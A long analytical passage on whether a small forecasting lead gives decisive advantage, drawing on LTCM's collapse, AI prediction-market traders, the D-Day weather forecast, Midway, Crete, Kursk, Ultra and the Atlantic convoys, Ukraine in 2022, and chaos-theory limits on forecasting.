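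The problem is worse for traders who manage other people's money, because their clients can't easily tell an unlucky forecaster from a bad one. In a numerical example by Shleifer and Vishny, fund managers know that an asset will be worth 100 on a certain date, and they invest everything they have in it at 90. Other traders then become more pessimistic, and the price drops to about 76. The clients see only the loss and withdraw some of their money. The loss and the withdrawals together leave the managers with 18 per cent less to invest. Holding the asset until that date would now earn 31 per cent instead of 11, but the managers have to sell part of what they hold, which pushes the price down further.

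Managers who foresee this danger hold back some cash. In the example, they do so if the chance of a further fall is more than about 35 per cent. Reputation also helps, because clients are slower to leave a fund with a long record of success. Shleifer and Vishny therefore expected established funds to earn more in the long run than new ones with the same forecasts, because the established funds would still have money to invest when prices were furthest from their true values.

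A year after that article appeared, the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed. Its directors included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel Prize in economics. The fund had earned about 40 per cent after fees in both 1995 and 1996 and slightly less than 20 per cent in 1997. Many of its trades were bets that the prices of similar assets would move closer together, as in the German bond example.

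The CFTC's *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, the US government's official report, shows how the leverage built up. At the end of 1997 the fund returned $2.7 billion to its investors, leaving $4.8 billion of capital, but apparently kept its positions the same size. By the end of August 1998 it had more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year. At that ratio, a 4 per cent fall in the assets' value wipes out the capital unless gains on other positions offset it.

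On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought safe ones, so the price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow grew wider instead. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August. It ended the month with $2.3 billion in capital and assets of more than 54 times that amount.

LTCM had over 60,000 trades on its books, but according to the CFTC report, the fund had spread its money across many markets and few strategies. Most of the trades depended on the same general forecast, that investors would become less worried about risk. If 60,000 equal bets have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, they reduce risk only as much as ten independent bets would. LTCM had modeled losses in different markets as nearly unrelated, but the Russian crisis caused losses in many markets at the same time.

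Some of the fund's positions were so large that it could not sell them quickly without driving the price against itself, and its lenders were demanding more collateral. On 23 September, 14 banks and brokerage firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund and control of its operations. The Federal Reserve helped to arrange the rescue but lent none of its own money, according to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*.

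LTCM probably overestimated its edge as well as running short of time, and there was little sign of either problem in its successful early years. The official report found that the fund's models had underestimated its risks and the effect of its own positions on prices. The rescuers still seem to have thought that some of the trades were worth holding. BloombergQuint's *Yes Bank Rescue* quotes their statement that they hoped to "ultimately realize the potential of the portfolio".

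### AI systems that trade

Scott Alexander reported in 2026, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the founder of an AI forecasting company called Preseen had told him the company's system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. The system traded on Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. Alexander calls this a 100,000-fold increase, but his figures give an increase of about 57,000-fold, equivalent to doubling the money roughly every two weeks.

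Another seven months at that pace would have turned the $2 million into $114 billion. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again, the founder said no. His system had already taken the easy money on Kalshi, and other people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. If his account is accurate, within months the system reached the limit of what its edge could earn.

Alexander also met someone from another AI forecasting company, FutureSearch, which claims to be beating the stock market by 25 per cent. It says its portfolio is *market-neutral*, meaning that bets on falling prices balance bets on rising ones, so a general rise in the market would not explain the profit. It also claims to have beaten the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believed both companies, though he acknowledged that the stock market returns could be luck.

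Both sets of results are self-reported, and successful founders are more likely than unsuccessful ones to talk about their returns at a conference. In a series of fair bets, someone who starts with $35 has about one chance in 57,000 of reaching $2 million before going broke. If 100,000 people tried it, one or two would probably succeed with no skill. Unlike a published total, an audited list of Preseen's bets could largely rule out luck, because thousands of small wins are much harder to explain by chance than a few enormous ones.

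Alexander thought the best AI systems and the best human forecasters were too close to tell apart, which makes the Preseen claim harder to believe. He attributed the profits mainly to speed and diligence. A person may need several hours to find a mispriced contract and several more to estimate the right price, and can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can do this for hundreds of contracts a week.

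As an invented example, suppose each pricing mistake leaves room for a $2,000 stake at an edge of 0.10, for an average profit of $200. A person who finds three mistakes a week makes $18,000 in 30 weeks. A system that finds 300 a week makes $1.8 million, though its forecasts are no more accurate. The system earns more because it can make more bets, which also makes its results more reliable. But its profits stop growing once it has found all the mistakes, and every rival system that looks for the same ones leaves fewer of them.

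Alexander expected that if AI systems kept improving, skilled humans would no longer make steady money on prediction markets, and bots would compete with one another for the losses of casual sports bettors. This would greatly change who profits, but would not necessarily make any one system dominant. Like the six fast firms in London, several systems could be far ahead of everyone else and still win and lose against one another.

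### Whether profits have become control

Medallion's owners became rich, and the fastest firms in London take most of the prizes, but neither lead gave its holder control over rival traders. This is partly because a losing trader can trade less, copy the winner or leave, while the opponent in gambler's ruin has to keep playing until their money is gone. A trader's losses also go to many people. The slower traders in London lose so little on each trade that most have no reason to change what they do, so they stay in business.

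The winners also depend on rules set by exchanges and regulators, who could take their advantage away. Aquilina and colleagues explain that an exchange could end latency races by collecting orders over a short interval and processing them together, so that arriving a few microseconds early would no longer matter. They estimate that removing the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. Fast firms have a strong financial reason to defend the present rules, and they may use some of their profits to do so, which could give them influence over regulators.

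LTCM's forecasters lost control of the fund to the firms on the other side of its trades, which owned it by the end of September. Those firms could take over without predicting prices better than LTCM did, because they still had money to put in when the fund had almost run out.

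## What foreknowledge has decided in war

A commander can seldom spread risk over thousands of small bets, as a trader can. In June 1944 General Dwight Eisenhower sent an Allied army across the English Channel to Normandy, relying on a weather forecast made about a day and a half ahead. His decision is the best-known real counterpart to the LessWrong commenter's first example, an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy.

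### A forecast two days ahead

Lawrence Hogben, a naval officer and one of the six Allied forecasters, described the problem in the *London Review of Books*. The parachutists needed a late full moon and the landing craft needed a rising tide at dawn, which left only 5, 6, 19 and 20 June. The planners also wanted a day of moderate wind and little cloud, followed by three quiet days. The forecasters used past records to put the odds against such weather on any one of those dates at 13 to 1.

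A fleet of that size takes a long time to set in motion. Eisenhower needed 36 to 48 hours' notice, according to the National WWII Museum's *Pressure, The D-Day Weather Forecast Story*. When the forecasters practised in May, their five-day forecasts were terrible, Hogben recalled, but they produced 18 two-day forecasts that were substantially correct. Two days was just long enough, and if they had been able to forecast only one day ahead, they could have told Eisenhower almost nothing that he still had time to use.

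Three teams, from the Met Office, the Admiralty and the American air force, made separate forecasts and then argued over the telephone. James Stagg, Eisenhower's chief meteorologist, presented the result. On the evening of 3 June, the Americans expected fair weather for the 5th, the planned date, and both British teams expected a storm. The Americans gave way overnight. Two hours before the main body was due to sail, Eisenhower postponed the landing. The storm arrived on the 5th, and Fleming (2004), in *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day*, cites measured winds of force six to seven in the Channel that day. Force four was enough to swamp landing craft.

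On the evening of the 4th, two of the three teams favoured the 6th. Eisenhower gave a provisional order that night, about 33 hours before the first landings, and confirmed it early the next morning. The forecasters expected the storm to move away to the north-east. Instead, it weakened quickly and moved south-east, as Mass (2021) explains in *Remembering The Critical D-Day Forecast*. According to an American Meteorological Society summary, the wind was still force four to five on the day, and the choppy sea made many of the troops sick. Persson studied transcripts of the forecasters' telephone calls in *Right for the Wrong Reason?* and concluded that if there was a break in the weather, it came for reasons they had not predicted.

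If Eisenhower had waited for the next suitable tides, on 19 June, relying on the forecast would have been ruinous. On the 17th all three teams predicted calm, but *D-Day Analyses* (2014), a reconstruction by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, shows that a north-easterly wind blew at force six or more from the 19th to the 22nd. It wrecked one of the two artificial harbours off the Normandy coast. The same forecasters had used the same methods and much the same sources for their earlier forecasts. Of the three forecasts on which Eisenhower might have staked the invasion, they got two right enough to be useful.

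Modern methods would have helped, within limits. ECMWF ran its forecasting system on the surviving observations from 1944 and predicted the main developments about two days ahead. At three and a half days, the same system made the 5th look calmer than it was and the 6th look doubtful, so a commander relying on it might have picked the wrong day. The University of Reading's *AI D-Day weather forecast falters under pressure* (2026) describes research in which an AI weather model produced 50 forecasts of the storm. They supported postponing the landing on the 5th, but implied a 30 per cent chance that the wind on the 6th would exceed the safety limit for landing craft, so Eisenhower would still have had to make a single, very large bet at odds of about 70 to 30.

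### What the Germans expected

On 4 June 1944 Major Lettau, chief meteorologist to Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, advised that no invasion would come in the next fortnight. The history writer Christopher Klein reports that the Luftwaffe's chief meteorologist thought gales and rough seas were unlikely to ease until mid-June. Rommel, who commanded the defence of the coast, went home to see his wife. *Behind Enemy Plans* (Podliska, Hecox and Sagun, 2021) reports that Admiral Theodor Krancke cancelled naval patrols because of the weather and lowered his crews' state of readiness the night before the landing, and that Field Marshal Hugo Sperrle grounded his aircraft. According to *The D-Day landing of June 1944* (Welker, Bieli and colleagues, 2014), high winds kept German reconnaissance planes on the ground, so their crews never saw the danger.

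Experts disagree about whether the Germans had worse information. The Allies had reports from ships and aircraft over the Atlantic and from stations in neutral Ireland, and they could read German weather reports because they had broken the Enigma cipher. Catherine Ross, the Met Office archivist quoted in its *D-Day*, believes the Germans had failed to break the Allied codes and so had almost no observations from Britain and its waters. On this account, only the Allies could follow a ridge of high pressure across the Atlantic. But Persson found from archived German charts that the German forecasters knew the broad weather pattern over most of the North Atlantic, probably because they had decoded American analyses.

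The two accounts may be compatible, since a forecaster who copies the pressure pattern from a decoded chart still has no British observations to plot on his own chart. ECMWF compared the British and German charts for the morning of 6 June with its reconstruction. Both charts were broadly right, but the British one placed the storm more accurately.

If Persson is correct, the Germans' most serious mistake was misjudging how rough a day Eisenhower would accept. They expected rough weather and got it, but Lettau reasoned that an enemy who had let three fine spells go by in May would not come in worse conditions. Eisenhower had the advantage of setting the standard himself, so he had to forecast only the weather. The Germans also had to predict what he would accept, which no weather station could have shown them.

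### What else the landing needed

Because they were surprised, the Germans missed some chances to do damage. In April, nine fast German torpedo boats had sunk two landing ships in Lyme Bay and killed 789 men. On D-Day, 15 such boats left Cherbourg at 4.30 a.m. and searched to the north, while the invasion fleet was to the south and east. Podliska and colleagues think the boats could have done severe damage if they had sailed earlier, in darkness and with a radar fix. Even so, five raids as deadly as the one in Lyme Bay would have sunk ten ships out of more than 5,000 and killed about 4,000 men in a force of 160,000.

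A better German forecast would not have removed the Allies' other advantages. Allied aircraft outnumbered German aircraft by 25 to 1 on D-Day, and Allied bombers had disabled three-quarters of the railways within 150 miles of Normandy. A deception campaign had persuaded the Germans to expect the main landing near Calais, and the German high command thought the Allies had enough ships to land 25 divisions at once, about three times the true number. Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt ordered two armoured divisions into action at 2.30 a.m., but the high command cancelled the order four hours later, while cloud could still have hidden their movement.

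A 1994 lecture published by King's College London recalls that the military writer Basil Liddell Hart complained of Western historians' reluctance to reflect on how superior the Allies were in Normandy. The D-Day weather forecast probably saved Eisenhower from a disaster on 5 June, but it mattered so much because he had an army, a fleet and command of the air to put at risk.

### An ambush at Midway and a defeat on Crete

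Codebreaking, a form of interception, can give a far larger lead than weather forecasting. In May 1942 American codebreakers in Hawaii, who could read parts of the Japanese navy's main code, found preparations for an attack on a place the Japanese called AF. They suspected AF was Midway, an American-held atoll in the central Pacific, and arranged for its garrison to radio, uncoded, that its water plant had broken down. The Japanese soon reported that AF was short of water. By the last week of May, Admiral Chester Nimitz knew the target, the approximate date and much of the Japanese plan.

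Nimitz had about a week's warning, which was enough for him to act. Repair crews patched up the damaged carrier *Yorktown* in three days, and three American carriers took up position north-east of Midway before Japanese submarines arrived to watch for them. Japan had the stronger fleet overall, but its commander had scattered it across the ocean, and foreknowledge let Nimitz gather enough forces near Midway to avoid being the weaker side there. Four Japanese carriers with about 250 aircraft faced three American carriers with about 230, and Nimitz had more than 100 other aircraft on the atoll.

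Even then, the Americans came close to wasting the ambush. On 4 June their torpedo squadrons attacked first, lost most of their planes and scored no hits. Dive-bombers from the *Enterprise* flew to the expected position and found empty sea. Their leader, Wade McClusky, kept searching as fuel ran low, spotted a Japanese destroyer that had stayed behind to hunt a submarine, and followed its course to the carriers. Dive-bombers from the *Yorktown* happened to arrive at almost the same moment, and within minutes the two groups had fatally damaged three of the four carriers. The *Hornet*'s dive-bombers never found the enemy that morning. Intelligence had put Nimitz's airmen within reach of the Japanese fleet, but finding it still depended partly on luck.

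A year earlier, on Crete, the defenders had comparable knowledge and lost. Major General Bernard Freyberg received summaries of German air force messages deciphered at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The British called such intelligence *Ultra*. About a week before the attack, Freyberg knew that parachutists would land at the island's main airfields, and he later learned the date. He had about 40,000 troops, including Greek units, and the Germans sent about 22,000.

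Many of Freyberg's men had just escaped from mainland Greece without their heavy weapons, and they had few working radios. The last British fighters left the day before the attack. The defenders still killed large numbers of parachutists on 20 May and held every airfield at nightfall. That night, the commander of the battalion above Maleme airfield withdrew because he had lost touch with two of his companies and thought the Germans had overrun them. German transport planes began landing reinforcements at Maleme the next day, and the island fell within two weeks.

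Historians dispute how much of this was Freyberg's fault. Antony Beevor argues that he misread the decrypts, feared a large sea landing that the Germans had never planned, and held back troops who could have retaken Maleme. Freyberg's son Paul maintained that his father had orders not to move troops on the evidence of Ultra alone, in case the Germans guessed its source. If so, Freyberg was like the attacker who must ignore some of his spy's reports, except that he had only one battle in which to use the decrypts.

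### Three months to prepare at Kursk

In the spring of 1943 the German army planned to cut off a large bulge in the Soviet front line around the city of Kursk. Marshal Georgy Zhukov predicted the attack in a report to Stalin on 8 April. Reconnaissance, agents abroad and information from British decrypts supported his prediction. Hitler kept postponing the operation, partly to wait for new tanks, and it did not begin until 5 July.

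Soviet commanders therefore had almost three months to prepare and the means to do so. Soldiers and civilians dug lines of trenches extending many miles behind the front, and engineers laid nearly a million mines. David Glantz and Jonathan House, in *The Battle of Kursk* (1999), count about 1.9 million Soviet troops, including reserves, against 780,000 Germans, and about 5,100 tanks against 2,900. The attackers advanced less than ten miles in the north and about 20 in the south before Hitler called off the offensive.

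The Soviets still suffered extremely heavy losses in their victory. Official Soviet figures give about 178,000 casualties for the defensive battle alone, and German casualties over the same days were roughly a third of that. The forecast helped Zhukov decide where to put a numerical advantage he already had, and when to hold back instead of attacking first, but it didn't make his soldiers fight more effectively than the Germans. Zhukov also needed Stalin to believe him, and in June 1941 Stalin had dismissed repeated warnings of the German invasion, many of them accurate.

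### Convoys with and without Enigma

Battles like Kursk are rare, but merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys every week for nearly six years, so the campaign against German submarines, or U-boats, was much more like a long series of bets than any of the cases above was. The Allies also gained, lost and regained their main source of information during the campaign.

From about June 1941 Bletchley Park read the U-boats' Enigma messages quickly enough to be useful. The Admiralty could see where groups of U-boats were waiting and steer convoys round them, which took hours. On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to a new Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and for more than ten months the codebreakers could read almost nothing they sent. In October sailors from HMS *Petard* recovered codebooks from a sinking U-boat, and Bletchley Park broke the cipher again on 13 December. The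 next table lists these dates beside the monthly losses to submarines from Stephen Roskill's official history, *The War at Sea*.

| Month | Bletchley Park's access to U-boat messages | Shipping sunk by submarines (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1941 | Good | 62,000 |
| January 1942 | Good | 327,000 |
| June 1942 | Almost none | 700,000 |
| November 1942 | Almost none | 729,000 |
| January 1943 | Restored, with delays | 203,000 |
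| March 1943 | Lost for about ten days | 627,000 |
| June 1943 | Mostly good | 96,000 |

The steepest rise in losses began in January 1942, while Bletchley Park could still read the messages, although losses seemed to rise when the decrypts stopped and fall when they resumed. The United States had just entered the war, and U-boats were sinking ships that sailed alone along its coast. The number of U-boats ready for operations also grew from about 90 at the start of the year to a little over 200 by the end. U-boats sank about 3,600 tons per operational boat in January, before the decrypts stopped, and about the same in November, before they resumed.

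German codebreaking also complicates the comparison. For much of 1942 and early 1943, the Germans could read many of the messages about Allied convoys, so the U-boats gained this advantage while the British were losing theirs. Winter storms probably account for part of the drop in January 1943. By the following summer, long-range aircraft, small escort carriers, better radar and additional warships had made the Atlantic far more dangerous for U-boats. We therefore can't credit codebreaking alone for the fall to 96,000 tons.

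Estimates of Ultra's effect therefore differ. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, cited a calculation that rerouting convoys saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping in the second half of 1941. That is about two-thirds of the 2.2 million tons that submarines sank in the whole year. W. J. R. Gardner, in *Decoding History* (1999), treated Ultra as one contribution among many and thought other historians had exaggerated it. Clay Blair went further in *Hitler's U-Boat War*, arguing that the U-boats never came close to cutting Britain off, since about 99 per cent of ships in transatlantic convoys arrived.

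The second half of 1941 is probably the best evidence of Ultra's effect, because most of the later changes hadn't yet happened. Rerouting was also easiest then, because with a few dozen U-boats at sea, a convoy could find a gap between them. Knowing the U-boats' positions helped less by March 1943, when there were so many that a convoy avoiding one group might sail into another, and convoys increasingly had to fight their way through.

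### Ukraine and a warning that did not deter

In autumn 2021, American and British intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. William Burns, the director of the CIA, went to Moscow in November to warn against it. In January 2022 he told Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that Russian troops would try to seize Hostomel airport, near Kyiv. On 18 February President Joe Biden said publicly that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack. The invasion began six days later.

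The Americans published much of their secret intelligence to persuade allies, discredit Russian pretexts and perhaps make Putin hesitate. France and Germany could also see the troops on the border, but many of their officials doubted that he would use them. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm for it to try. The French may have been right about the harm, but they assumed that Putin had reached the same conclusion.

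Accurate warning did not prevent the war because Putin evidently expected to win even against an enemy who knew he was coming, and Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight. Western governments did use the warning to prepare sanctions and send anti-tank weapons. Ukraine also moved many of its aircraft and air defences shortly before the first missiles struck, and its troops stopped the Russians from using Hostomel to fly in reinforcements. But Zelensky had played down the danger in public to avoid a panic, and Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the east. In a 2022 study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues estimated that Russian troops outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by 12 to 1.

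Those troops failed to take the capital, which surprised the Americans too. Officials who had correctly predicted the invasion had expected Kyiv to fall within days. They knew Russia's plan much better than they knew how well either army would fight.

### Why leaders disregard correct warnings

Roberta Wohlstetter wrote the classic study of this problem, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American officials were reading Japan's diplomatic code before the attack in December 1941, and several clues seem obvious now. Wohlstetter called such clues *signals* and the irrelevant or misleading information around them *noise*. The signals of an attack on Hawaii lay among many clues that pointed to South-East Asia, the Soviet Union or no attack at all, and they were easy to pick out only after the attack.

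The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 essay, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the worst ones usually come from leaders who discount a warning rather than from the people who collect the information. An attacker can also postpone an attack, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Israel mobilised some of its forces in the spring of 1973, at considerable expense, and no attack came. When similar signs appeared that autumn, its leaders waited too long to mobilise, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

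A little arithmetic shows why a sensible leader may ignore a good warning service. Suppose an attack comes on average in one week out of 500. The service raises the alarm in 90 per cent of the weeks when an attack is coming, and in 5 per cent of the others. The chance that a given alarm is genuine is

(0.9 × 0.002) / (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.998),

or about 3.5 per cent. If a better service halves the rate of false alarms, the figure rises to 6.7 per cent, and a leader who ignores an alarm will still be right 14 times out of 15.

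Whether the improvement matters depends on how the harm of a needless mobilisation compares with the harm of being caught unprepared. If being caught unprepared would do 20 times as much harm, and mobilising would prevent all of that harm, the leader should act whenever the chance of attack is above 5 per cent. She should then ignore the first service and follow the second. If the harm is only ten times as great, the threshold rises to 10 per cent and she should ignore both. A small gain in accuracy therefore changes her decision only if it moves her estimate of the chance of attack past the threshold.

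### How much credit intelligence deserves

In *Intelligence in War* (2003), the British military historian John Keegan compared cases from Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet in 1798 to the Second World War. He concluded that intelligence is usually necessary but rarely enough, because fighting decides wars. Crete was his example of foreknowledge that failed to save a defender. He also thought that the victory at Midway depended heavily on chance as well as on codebreaking.

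Hinsley estimated that Ultra shortened the war by at least two years and perhaps by four. He reasoned that without it the Allies would have lost more ships and taken longer to win in North Africa, and so could not have landed in Normandy until 1946 at the earliest. His estimate depends on a long chain of hypothetical events. One objection is that the United States had an atomic bomb by July 1945, which might have ended the war in Europe before any delayed landing.

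Keegan and Hinsley disagree less than these summaries suggest. Hinsley believed that American and Soviet resources would eventually have won the war for the Allies anyway, so he too thought that Ultra had more effect on how long the war lasted and how destructive it was than on who won. Shortening a world war by two years is an enormous effect, but it does not show that better information can make the weaker side win.

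Statistics do little to show how much foreknowledge matters in battle. One database prepared for the US Army covers about 660 battles since 1600 and records which side historians judged to have had better intelligence, but those historians knew who had won. Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) compared twentieth-century operations with and without surprise, and found that attackers who achieved surprise suffered far fewer casualties relative to the enemy. But surprise is a rough stand-in for better prediction, and competent armies are probably better both at achieving surprise and at fighting. No quantitative study seems to have measured how much a given gain in forecasting accuracy changes the chance of winning a battle, controlling for the armies' size and quality.

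### When a lead paid

How much notice a commander needs depends on what he plans to do with it. The Admiralty could turn a convoy within hours, Eisenhower needed a day and a half to launch his fleet, and Nimitz needed about a week to repair a carrier and set an ambush. Zhukov needed more than a week to build his defences at Kursk. One more day of foresight would have helped Eisenhower a great deal on 3 June but would have helped Zhukov very little in May.

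The forces must also suit the threat. Freyberg outnumbered his attackers but had no aircraft, and could not have obtained any in the week of warning he had. Zhukov had both the troops and the time to move them. Even at Midway, the most favourable case for a side with fewer resources, Nimitz needed enough aircraft to match those on the Japanese carriers on the day.

Secrecy mattered most where the enemy could easily change his plans. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected a leak more than once, but the investigators he assigned wrongly concluded that Enigma was safe. If they had discovered that the British were reading it, he could have changed the system and removed the British lead at once. Secrecy mattered less with Putin, who learned from the newspapers that the Americans knew his intentions and attacked anyway.

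Finally, somebody with authority had to believe the forecast and act on it. Nimitz trusted his codebreakers when some officers in Washington expected an attack elsewhere. On the afternoon of 5 June 1944, according to Podliska and colleagues, German intelligence reported from radio intercepts that the invasion would come the next day. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, took the invasion for a feint and did not order his reserve fighters to France until the 7th.

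Most of the leads that helped were also large. Nimitz and the Admiralty were reading the enemy's messages, while their opponents had to guess. The Normandy forecast is the closest case to the small lead the commenter had in mind. It let Eisenhower use a day of marginal weather for an attack he already had the strength to make.

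## How far forecasting can improve on the best humans

Eisenhower's forecasters could usefully predict the weather two days ahead, and modern weather forecasters can often do so more than a week ahead. The atmosphere was as predictable in 1944 as it is now, so the earlier forecasters must have been far from the limit of what can be predicted. Premise 1 of the argument for small leads is that foresight can still improve beyond that of the best humans, which is true only if today's best human forecasters are also some way from the limit. How far they are from it depends on how much of the remaining uncertainty comes from ignorance, which a better forecaster could reduce, and how much no forecaster could reduce.

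### How small errors limit a forecast

In a *chaotic* system, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of pinball, in which no player or computer can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers. Suppose each bounce makes any error in the ball's predicted position ten times as large. A starting error of a hundredth of a millimetre then grows to a centimetre after three bounces. If a centimetre is the most a player can tolerate, she can plan three bounces ahead. A rival whose starting error is a tenth of hers can plan four, and one whose starting error is a millionth can plan nine.

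More generally, an error that starts at e₀ grows to about e₀ × exp(λt) after time t, where λ measures how quickly the system magnifies errors. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest tolerable size, E. Solving for that time gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(E/e₀).

Each halving of the starting error extends the forecast horizon by (ln 2)/λ, the time an error takes to double. Twenty halvings make the starting measurement about a million times as precise but extend the horizon by only twenty doubling times.

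We can use the same formula to compare two rivals. If sides A and B have equally good models but start with errors a and b, then A sees further than B by

(1/λ) × ln(b/a).

A side with data twice as good can forecast one doubling time further than its rival, whatever level of error the task can tolerate. Forecasting twice as far requires much better data. If the rival's starting error is a thousandth of the tolerable error, the better side must reduce its own to a millionth. One side can therefore forecast further than the other in a chaotic system, but only slightly further unless its information is enormously better.

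A player can sometimes avoid the problem by acting instead of predicting. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, points out that a pinball player can react faster or hit the ball so it misses the most chaotic parts of the table.

### A day a decade

Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, reported that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated from simulations that cutting the starting error to a tenth would extend forecasts by up to five days. A five-day gain would mean that errors double about every day and a half.

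At that rate, each extra day requires cutting errors by about 37 per cent, and four extra days require cutting them to about a sixth. Weather services achieved that reduction with satellites, faster computers and better models, and would need to repeat it to gain another four days.

Better measurement may extend weather forecasts only up to a limit. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist who helped found the study of chaos, argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to them. Measuring ever smaller features would therefore extend forecasts by less and less. If the first halving of the error added a day, and each later halving added 60 per cent as much time as the one before, all the halvings together would add only two and a half days. Zhang and colleagues put the ultimate limit for forecasting day-to-day weather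 at about two weeks.

AI models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, have recently improved on older forecasting methods. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the leading conventional system on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures, though that count doesn't show the size of its lead. ECMWF, which runs the conventional system, put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures. While errors are still growing exponentially, reducing them by 20 per cent keeps a forecast equally accurate for about 12 hours longer, a third of the time errors take to double. AI models still can't remove the uncertainty from a difficult forecast, as the attempt to re-forecast the D-Day storm showed.

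One result from 2025 seems to challenge the two-week limit. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim used later weather, which no forecaster has in advance, to find the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts for 2020 from GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model. With these, the average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and the forecasts beat the baseline for more than 30 days. The same starting conditions reduced a different AI model's error by 21 per cent at most, so many of the corrections probably made up for GraphCast's own faults. Selz and Craig (2023) also found that an AI weather model failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, a fault that makes the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

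### Whether long-range skill stops paying

Barak and Edelman extended the pattern from weather to the strategy of companies and countries. They cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified *superforecasters*, people who consistently predict world events better than most. Tetlock advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on the ones in between. Barak and Edelman thought that elaborate plans of moves and countermoves are not much use in strategy over many years, because it depends on too many people who are each hard to predict.

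AI Impacts accepts part of Barak and Edelman's argument but corrects its account of skill. Finding the best rule of thumb and knowing when to apply it can be difficult, so the best possible long-range forecast may still take a lot of skill. But each further increase in intelligence helps less as forecasts reach further ahead. AI Impacts also thinks the argument gives reason to expect a smaller difference between humans and AI, but doesn't show that the difference is likely to be close to zero. A small difference could still be enough for a competitor who needs only a slight lead.

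In the LessWrong discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment who doubted that evolution had brought human brains near the limits of performance, objected to the comparison with weather. Weather varies around a fairly stable climate, so someone who cannot predict next year's weather can fall back on the average. Economic growth and technology do not settle into a fixed distribution. A forecaster in 1900 who assumed that transport in 2000 would resemble the average of past centuries would have been badly wrong. Small differences in understanding can also matter more over time. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is 2.7 times as large after 50 years, and one that grows by 3 per cent is 4.4 times as large, so knowing the right rate is a bigger advantage at 50 years than at five.

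Barak replied that one can split such a future into a continuing trend and a chaotic part. A fairly simple baseline predicts the trend about as well as anything can, and the chaotic part is just noise over the long run. He added that complex rules are more sensitive to noise than simple ones, and that mathematicians have proved theorems of this kind in a field called the analysis of Boolean functions.

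A standard example from that field illustrates his point. Suppose a forecaster gets each yes-or-no fact about the present right 90 per cent of the time. If the future depends on one fact, she predicts it correctly 90 per cent of the time. If it depends on whether the number of true facts among ten is even or odd, a single mistake reverses her answer, and she is right only about 55 per cent of the time. But if it depends on which way the majority of several hundred facts point, she is still right about 80 per cent of the time. The theorems are therefore a stronger objection to plans in which every step must succeed than to a forecaster who weighs a large amount of evidence.

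Kosoy found Barak's claim suspect unless he could make it more rigorous. She argued that many processes run at once on different timescales, and that the fast ones influence the slow ones. A planner can start from a slow process, such as the growth of an industry, and work backwards to what to do today. Her argument seems right for some slow processes. A government that counts this year's births knows roughly how many 18-year-olds it will have in 18 years, although it can't predict what any of them will do. But every side can make this simple projection from a census, so it doesn't give a better forecaster much of a lead.

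Barak also drew on the Swedish army scores. He reasoned that if extra intelligence kept helping leaders throughout the human range, unusually intelligent people should have a clear advantage in those jobs. Barak and Edelman would then have expected chief executives to score about three standard deviations above the mean, but the heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above it. AI Impacts suggests that companies may instead be accepting less intelligence in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma. A participant in the discussion added that humans may all be so close together on the scale of possible planning ability that luck and other factors hide the differences. Barak granted that he could not rule out a large advantage far beyond the human range but saw no evidence for one. The Swedish scores are not evidence either way, because everyone in the sample was within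 that range.

### A prediction about elections and wars

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies a similar idea to world events. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the remaining error to be *irreducible*, meaning that it comes from chance in the events themselves, and they think skilled people are already close to that limit. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the prediction a great test case, although he disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things.

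They were thinking particularly of teams of trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, so an AI system that was slightly better than every individual forecaster would not clearly prove them wrong. Such a system could still have a lead over anyone without a good team.

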